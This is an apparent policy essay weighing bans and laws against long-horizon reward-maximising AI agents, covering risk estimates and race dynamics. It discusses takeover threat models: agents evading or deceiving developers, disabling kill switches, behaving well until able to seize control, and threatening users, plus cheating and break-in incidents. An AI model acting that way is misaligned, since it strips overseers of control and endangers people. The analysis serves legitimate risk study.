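The ban would still allow chatbots, predictors, narrow scientific systems like AlphaFold and agents with short horizons. People would forgo agents that could run a company or direct a ten-year research programme better than any person. Limited designs don't fully replace these. For example, an agent trained with MONA tends to miss good strategies that its overseer can't recognise.

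If the ban ended once somebody could verify a safe design, it would only delay the benefits of capable planners, but that delay could still do great harm. Suppose a capable planner would save 10 million lives a year through medical research, and that waiting for a verified one takes ten years. An additional 100 million people would die during the delay. Building the agent now would cause more deaths on average than waiting if the chance that it killed everyone was above about 1.2%, which is 100 million divided by a world population of about 8 billion. Counting future generations would make this threshold much lower.

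These figures are invented, but they illustrate the dispute. Cohen puts the overall risk of extinction from AI above 35%, so for him the comparison clearly favours the ban. Someone who thought the risk was one in 10,000 could reasonably see the ban as a terrible mistake if they left future generations out of the calculation. The argument about testing implies that developers can't easily gather evidence that the risk is small.

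### European and Californian law

No law in force in Europe or California bans agents of this kind. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on a milder approach, in which developers write, publish and follow safety frameworks.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its provider must then evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. As Osogami notes, the Act's definition of systemic risk doesn't explicitly mention human extinction, though a large enough failure would qualify. A voluntary code of practice under the Act does name loss of control as a risk that signatories must assess. They also promise not to proceed with a model if they find its risks unacceptable, but they make that judgement themselves. The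 European Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market. The Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so it could keep a dangerous agent from European customers but couldn't stop a developer from training it.

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from the office of Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, it requires the largest AI companies to disclose their safety protocols and report the most critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. The law counts a model's evasion of its developer's control as a possible source of catastrophic risk. However, a loss of control is reportable only if it kills or injures somebody, so a break-in that caused no injuries would not be reportable as a loss of control.

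SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds the same two features in New York's law. Under these rules, the authorities could learn of a long-term planner that had begun to misbehave, but SB 53 gives the state no power to forbid its training or release.

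California may go further than SB 53, which doesn't directly restrict development. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that on 7 December 2026 state lawmakers introduced a package that would impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and require emergency shutdown plans. The moratorium would cover a different category from the 2024 proposal, since an agent can plan decades ahead without improving itself, but the two would overlap if developers used self-improvement to reach superhuman planning. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, could be an obstacle because it would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Nobody has formally introduced it.

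### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals as they stood on 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None is law, and any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

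Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in a House committee. Trahan has since revised the bill, but Obernolte has not formally supported the revision so far. Her version sets no binding federal safety standards and leaves in place stronger state laws, many of which the July version would have overridden.

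The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's "development, deployment, or internal use" if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That includes the risk that a model evades control and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers would also have to report any loss of control, even if it hurt no one. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office explains that a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only if the Secretary found such a risk again. If the developer challenged an order, the Secretary would have to justify it.

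Because it includes power over development, this version could stop a training run, but only for a particular model and only temporarily. Preventing an agent from being built for ten years would take about 40 consecutive orders. Each would require a finding that the danger was present or impending, and a well-behaved long-term planner would avoid providing evidence of that. The text also defines a frontier model as one that has already been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it is doubtful that an order could cover a first run that had only just begun. The regulator could raise this threshold but not lower it, even though better algorithms would be a reason to lower it.

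Under the Act's standard for ordinary oversight, a developer's precautions would be acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A very useful long-term planner might therefore pass, while the 2024 proposal would forbid it however useful it was.

Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and would rely on independent organisations to check models. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. But requiring approval for release doesn't prevent training, and an agent capable of taking over could be dangerous before its developer applied for approval.

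**The SAFE AI Act.** Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline in November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, describes it as a minimum that states could exceed. A discussion draft that followed in December would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. The Commerce Secretary could block a release, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

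This draft comes closest to the 2024 proposal. It would let a government centre limit how fast capabilities grow, or limit the "inputs to the development of frontier models", which would presumably include computing power. A low enough limit on inputs would prevent anyone subject to the law from training a highly capable planner, but a limit on growth would only delay them. If each new model were allowed twice the computing power of the last, the seventh new model could use 128 times as much as the original. The centre could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The centre would not have to use these powers, and most of the law would take effect only after 18 months, though the Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

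| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Could it stop training? | Could it stop release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 *Science* proposal | Published article | Yes, before training begins | Yes |
| EU AI Act | In force | No | Yes, in the EU |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | In committee; Trahan has revised it | Temporarily, if the risk is imminent | Temporarily, if the risk is imminent |
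| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate | Not by requiring approval for release | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes, if the regulator sets strict limits on inputs | Yes |

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from Representative Ted Lieu's office, describes another bill, proposed in July, that would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. This ability would be useful against a system that misbehaves by mistake, but it would help against a capable long-term planner only until the agent managed to disable the switch.

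## Whether someone would build one anyway

The usual argument that someone would build a dangerous reward-maximising AGI anyway is that competition leaves developers no choice, because anyone who holds back will lose to a rival who doesn't. If that is right, a ban would stop the developers it covers, but others beyond its reach would still build the system.

### The race as a game

Suppose two rival companies or governments can each build a very capable reward maximiser or hold back. If only one builds, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. If both build, the advantages cancel out. Building carries a probability P of a disaster in which each side loses 100, and P is the same whether one side builds or both do. The table gives the average payoff to each side, with the first rival's payoff first. All the figures are invented.

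| What the rivals do | Payoffs if P = 5% | Payoffs if P = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only the first builds | 5, −15 | −20, −40 |
| Both build | −5, −5 | −30, −30 |

At a 5% risk, each side does better by building, whether or not the other side builds. It gets 5 instead of 0 if the other side holds back, and −5 instead of −15 if the other side builds. So both build, and both end up worse off than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the usual form of the race argument.

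At a 30% risk, each side does better by holding back if the other does too. But if the other side is building, the danger exists anyway, and holding back only adds a competitive loss. There are now two stable outcomes, and trust decides between them. Building always improves a side's position by 10, but it adds to the danger only if the other side is holding back. If the probability of that is q, holding back is better when

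100 × P × q > 10, or q > 0.1/P

At a 30% risk, each side will hold back only if it is more than 33% sure that the other will too. At 15% it needs to be more than 67% sure, and below 10% it will build even if it is certain that the other won't. Both sides also have to believe that the risk is high enough. If one puts it at 30% and the other at 5%, the second will build, and the first will build too because it expects this.

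Verification helps in both cases. At a 30% risk, inspections can assure each side that the other isn't building. At 5%, they can deter cheating if they reveal it early enough for the other side to start building too. A cheat who is caught in time gets −5 instead of 5, so cheating loses on average if the chance of being caught is above 50%. An agreement can therefore hold even between rivals who think disaster unlikely. They still have to agree to stop together, because once both are building, neither gains by stopping alone.

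Trusting every other developer to hold back gets harder as the number of possible builders grows. If each of 20 other developers has an independent 99% chance of holding back, the chance that they all do is 82%. With 50 other developers it is 61%, which is no longer enough at a 15% risk. An agreement is much easier to keep while only a few organisations can afford the necessary chips.

### Whether competition settles the outcome

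*The Competitive Engines of AGI-Induced Extinction*, the first chapter of a book about superintelligence, makes the strongest version of the race argument. It describes humanity's loss of control as "the deterministic unfolding of cause and effect". It argues that companies that cut safety will beat those that don't, and a government that slows down will let its rivals take the lead. On this view, a treaty would only drive the work into secret laboratories. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large facilities, but AGI requires only knowledge, code and computing power, and the computing power will eventually be cheap enough for independent builders.

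These pressures are real, but they determine the outcome only if the payoffs never change. The chapter calls the race a textbook case of game theory, yet it assumes that no reason to stop could outweigh the need to keep going. In the table, a large enough risk of disaster is such a reason if both sides recognise it. The claim that reckless companies always win also fits poorly with the wide differences in cheating rates. The model that cheated least in Gray Swan's tests came from OpenAI, one of the market leaders. Customers have reasons to avoid an agent that cheats them, but they can't avoid a fault they can't see, so the market protects much less against a model that behaves well until it can take control.

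The best part of the argument is its prediction that computing will become cheap. The chapter accepts that building AGI is extremely resource-intensive now. If the cost keeps falling, an agreement among a few large developers will eventually leave out too many others. That would limit how long a ban could last, but a 20-year delay might be enough to find a safe design. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, has criticised the general habit of treating any nonzero pressure as if it were unlimited.

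*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) gives a subtler reason to expect the pressure to last. As long as AI systems are safe, researchers will keep making them more powerful. A developer with a perfectly controlled system could probably gain a lot of power by giving up a little control, and over a long period that temptation might become overwhelming. This is good reason to doubt that any single success would end the danger. But like Yampolskiy's argument about security systems, it doesn't establish how long people could resist.

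### Sutton's argument for succession

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, believes that AI will inevitably succeed humanity. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a four-part argument:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
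3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Even if he is right, his argument doesn't show that the successor would be a reward maximiser or that the transfer of power would be a catastrophe. None of its four steps is about reward maximisers. He expects succession to "digital intelligence or augmented humans", so people who had improved their own minds would count as successors, and he says the outcome could be good or bad.

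The first step is also too weak for the argument, since rival governments have agreed to ban particular weapons. The second and third steps have no time limit. The fourth assumes that nobody can build a very intelligent system that lacks the means or the motive to acquire power, but the designers of Scientist AI are trying to build such a system.

Sutton encouraged people to take pride in the transition, as parents might in their children. He thought humanity's record was poor enough to justify being open to change. Patel accepted all four steps but not Sutton's attitude. He pointed out that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, and that someone living under the tsar would have wanted to know which kind was coming. He suggested giving AI systems good values, as parents try to do with children. Sutton doubted that there are values everyone could agree on,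 but he thought that change should be voluntary, which a takeover by a system protecting its reward would not be.

### Who wants to build such agents

David Silver and Richard Sutton, who helped write *Reward is enough*, described their preferred route to more capable AI in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect a new generation of agents to become superhuman mainly by learning from the results of their own actions instead of from human text. The agents would pursue goals over long periods. Their rewards would come from measurements of the world, such as a user's heart rate or exam results, and user feedback would adjust which measurements counted.

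This is close to the agent in the 2022 argument. Two of the field's leading researchers recommend building something like it, which is direct evidence for part of the claim that someone would build such an agent.

Steven Byrnes, who works on how to give such agents safe goals, agrees with much of Silver and Sutton's forecast but thinks their safety plan would fail. An agent rewarded for a user's fitness might force the user to exercise by threatening to kill them. Silver and Sutton would let the user's feedback change the reward, but Byrnes replies that this doesn't help if every combination of measurements the reward could be based on leads to something terrible when maximised.

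He also explains why developers might not notice the danger in time. When an agent misbehaves today, its programmers edit the reward or the training environment and try again. This will keep working, and keep making products better and more profitable, until an agent plans well enough to treat the programmers' interventions as another obstacle. In terms of the game, developers would see strong evidence that P is low until shortly before it became high. Experience alone may therefore never lead rivals to the shared belief in disaster that would make them stop.

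Byrnes thinks that a safe reward function and training environment probably exist but that nobody has found them, so he doesn't accept the no-remedy claim. He also doesn't think shortening the horizon would avoid the main difficulty, because he thinks long-term goals are probably necessary for real AGI. If he is right, designs such as MONA will always be at a disadvantage in a race.

### Christiano's warning

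In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. That November he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he began by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that anyone trying to stop them, including the US president, would have as little effect as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

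Christiano has given several estimates, which measure different things. He puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Over three years, he puts it near 50% if AI companies fail to take proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*). He also estimates a one-in-three chance that, without any slowdown, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). That last estimate is about what a system could do, so it doesn't contradict the 10%.

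Christiano wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence while it was still improving rapidly. The American companies would then have lost their lead and could no longer slow down, even if they saw their models going wrong.

In a statement on joining the board, he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level (quoted in Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). This is serious evidence that the incentives for caution are weak, because he is an expert who sits on the board of a leading developer. But his figures are personal judgements about AI takeover in general, and he gives no separate estimate for reward maximisers. They also count against inevitability, because he thinks that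 what companies do next makes a large difference.

### Proposals for a halt

Some of the people most convinced that superintelligence would be catastrophic if built reject the claim that someone will inevitably build it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, call for an international halt to its development, so they think people can still prevent it.

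Their colleagues at MIRI have worked out what a halt might require. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare four ways that governments might respond to advanced AI:

- Under "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous development, then use them.
- In a US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide.
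- Under "Light-Touch", companies carry on with little government interference, much as they did in 2025.
- Under "Threat of Sabotage", countries keep progress slow by threatening to disrupt one another's projects.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
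| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements. The low ratings in the first row depend on their assumption that a halt works once countries agree to it. They acknowledge that a halt would be difficult to achieve, would delay the benefits of AI, and would not be a complete strategy. It would last until researchers had good reason to be confident about going further, which might take decades.

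The off switch is the more persuasive half of the proposal, because people who disagree about the danger could still support it. Governments would learn to monitor specialised chips and large computing facilities before they needed to stop anyone. In the game, verification would then already be available, so rivals could act on evidence of danger without first spending years designing inspections. Sabotage instead makes a solitary attempt to build less likely to succeed. Barnett and Scher warn that it remains stable only while countries can see and disrupt each other's projects, and it risks starting a war.

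Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think how fast people and organisations change will mostly determine AI's effects. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence.

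Resilience would be valuable even if a halt failed. Better-protected computers, power grids and laboratories raise the capability an agent would need before a takeover became worth attempting. They also limit the damage from weaker systems, which gives people more chances to learn from mistakes. But resilience can't be the only defence against the agent in the 2022 argument, which by definition can overcome whatever defences exist. The disagreement with MIRI is therefore largely about whether such an agent could arrive before institutions had time to adapt.

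### Technologies that people have restrained

Cappelen and colleagues mention agreements against chemical weapons and taboos against human cloning as possible models for a ban on more powerful AI. They also cite the abolition of slavery as a case where humanity gave up a profitable institution after a long moral debate.

All three have limits as precedents. Syria used sarin against civilians in 2013, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty banning them. In the United States, slavery ended only after a civil war. Governments lose almost nothing by forgoing human cloning because it would bring little profit or military power, whereas a very capable AI agent would offer both. The most important difference is that the prohibition on chemical weapons is worth having even though some governments break it, but a single violation of a ban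 on dangerous reward maximisers could be enough to cause a catastrophe if the conditional claim is correct.

In other respects, AI may be easier to control than slavery or cloning. Training the most advanced models takes large numbers of scarce chips that are extremely hard to manufacture, and neither slavery nor cloning had a comparable bottleneck. Cappelen and colleagues describe proposals for monitoring the chips.

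They think an accident is one way a ban might happen. Small accidents are likely but easy to ignore, while accidents large enough to shock everyone are less likely. To lead to a ban, an accident must clearly be the fault of an AI system, and it must be one that no simple fix would have prevented. The break-ins of 2026 meet the first condition better than the second. A testing error contributed to the Claude incidents, so it was easy to conclude that the remedy was to configure tests properly.

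Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They infer that some people should work on making sure accidents lead to bans, instead of only on preventing accidents. But they also accept that a near-accident could lead to a ban. This suggests that preventing accidents and publishing the details of what nearly happened would be a much better policy than tolerating disasters.

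### Cohen's estimate of survival

Cohen wrote *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* for a prize competition in 2022. He estimated the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe at any point in the future, given that somebody deploys AGI by 2070. He listed the ways humanity might survive and gave each a deliberately generous probability, so that the remaining probability would be a minimum estimate of the risk.

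| How humanity survives | Cohen's probability | Chance of catastrophe if this way were impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Governments pass and enforce laws against dangerous agents | 20% | 59% |
| One group or small alliance stops everyone else, using ordinary weapons, spyware or weaker AI | 15% | 54% |
| A group does the same with a very advanced AI that avoids the flaw in the 2022 argument | 13% | 52% |
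| Almost nobody runs such agents carelessly, although nothing prevents it | 3% | 42% |
| Careless developers' agents all happen to avoid the flaw | 10% | 49% |
| Total | 61% | – |

That leaves a 39% chance of catastrophe. The first three rows, in which people deliberately prevent the danger, account for 48 of the 61 percentage points for avoiding it. Without them, the chance of catastrophe would be 87%. The estimate is therefore mainly a forecast about politics and enforcement, despite the essay's title. It also contradicts the claim that someone would build a dangerous agent anyway, since it implies a nearly even chance that people will stop every such agent.

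The figure for laws depends heavily on countries acting together. Cohen considered twelve jurisdictions. For ten, he estimated the probability of passing a suitable law, and for Iran and Russia, the probability that nobody able to build advanced AI would want to live there. These estimates ranged from 50% to 90%. A thirteenth condition was that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber would either find that nowhere he wanted to live allowed such work, or retire first. Cohen put the chance that all thirteen conditions hold at 30%, and the chance that governments also enforce the laws at 20%. If the conditions were independent, the chance of all thirteen would be only about 0.1%. If they were as closely linked as his figures allow, it would be 50%.

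Some linkage is reasonable, because a frightening accident would alarm every government at once, and the United States and China could pressure smaller countries. But the evidence doesn't show whether 30% or 5% is closer to the truth. If the figure were 5% and enforcement were equally reliable, the legal path would be worth about 3% and the chance of catastrophe would rise to about 56%.

The second and third rows are also generous, because they require a group to spy on or attack everyone able to build a dangerous agent, without the permission of all the governments concerned. Cohen gave this a 35% chance of being tried and a 28% chance of being tried successfully, which implies that four attempts in five would work. He asked which existing organisation would have the ambition to threaten programmers in England, Israel and the US defence department, as well as in Russia. A reader who rejects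 these two rows but keeps the other figures would put the chance of catastrophe at 67%.

Cohen added the five probabilities as if no two of these things could happen together, which gives the highest possible total. If the five were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be about 48%, leaving a 52% chance of catastrophe. If they overlapped completely, the chance of survival would be 20%, the probability of the most likely one.

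Doubts about the 2022 argument itself belong in the last row. A single dangerous agent could be enough to cause a catastrophe, so all the careless developers' agents have to avoid the flaw. If each of ten agents had an independent 50% chance of meeting all six assumptions, the chance that none of them did would be about 0.1%. Cohen's 10% is much higher, which makes sense if whatever makes an assumption false for one advanced agent tends to make it false for all of them. A reader who thinks that advanced agents in general would not seize their reward might put this row at 40%, which would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 9%.

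### Survival stories

Cappelen and colleagues use a similar method for AI in general, over a few thousand years. They describe four layers of protection:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
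- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail. Each layer's probability of failure assumes that the earlier layers have failed, so multiplying the four probabilities gives the chance of destruction. Destruction here includes near-extinction and people losing the ability to control their own lives, but not the loss of political control alone.

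| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Hopeful about alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Hopeful about a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

Cappelen and colleagues think that the difficulties facing each layer rule out strong optimism, and that the chance of destruction is at least 5%. To get below 5%, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance must be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work.

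Multiplying the chances of failure and adding the chances of each survival path are the same calculation if the inputs match. In Cohen's list, for example, the second path has a 15% chance overall, or about 19% if the first has failed. But adding can lead people to count the same piece of luck twice, and multiplying can lead them to forget that if one layer fails, the next is more likely to fail too. A world too divided to ban dangerous AI would probably also be bad at overseeing it, so someone who assigned every layer a 50% chance of failure out of habit would underestimate the chance that they all fail.

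Two published commentaries criticise the method from the other direction. The philosopher Leonard Dung argues that it tends to overestimate the danger, because people may leave out ways to survive. His example is a world with many superhuman systems that do not share human goals but would each stop any other from taking over. Cappelen and colleagues classify this as a limiting case of oversight, but Dung replies that a scenario affects the estimate only if people think about it when choosing their figures. Arguments that list routes to destruction tend to underestimate the danger, because they may leave out some routes. Dung therefore treats the estimate from survival stories as an upper limit on the risk and the estimate from destruction stories as a lower limit. If the lower limit is above the upper, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

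Dung's point also applies to Cohen, who wrote that there were no other paths to survival. His generous figures make 39% a minimum only if he listed every path. He had a reason to leave out Dung's scenario, since he had argued that powerful reward maximisers could agree to share control instead of restraining one another. But that argument is uncertain, and even a modest chance that it is wrong would lower the estimate. He also left out dangers that don't come from the flaw in the 2022 argument, and including them would raise the estimate.

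Svarc's *Defending Alignment* disputes the case against the third layer. He observes that nation states also have long-term goals and come into conflict with people, yet nobody concludes from this alone that they will destroy humanity. Anyone who predicts destruction needs to explain how conflict would lead to it. He adds that an agent may find power useful without wanting unlimited power, and that much of the evidence cited against current alignment methods involves older systems or deliberately constructed examples.

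These are good objections to a general argument about AI with unspecified goals. They have less force against the 2022 argument, which names competition for energy as the mechanism. Someone applying the survival-story method to reward maximisers would therefore give alignment a lower chance than for AI in general. But they would also have to add the possibility that powerful AI arrives and nobody builds it as a reward maximiser, which Cappelen and colleagues did not need to consider separately.
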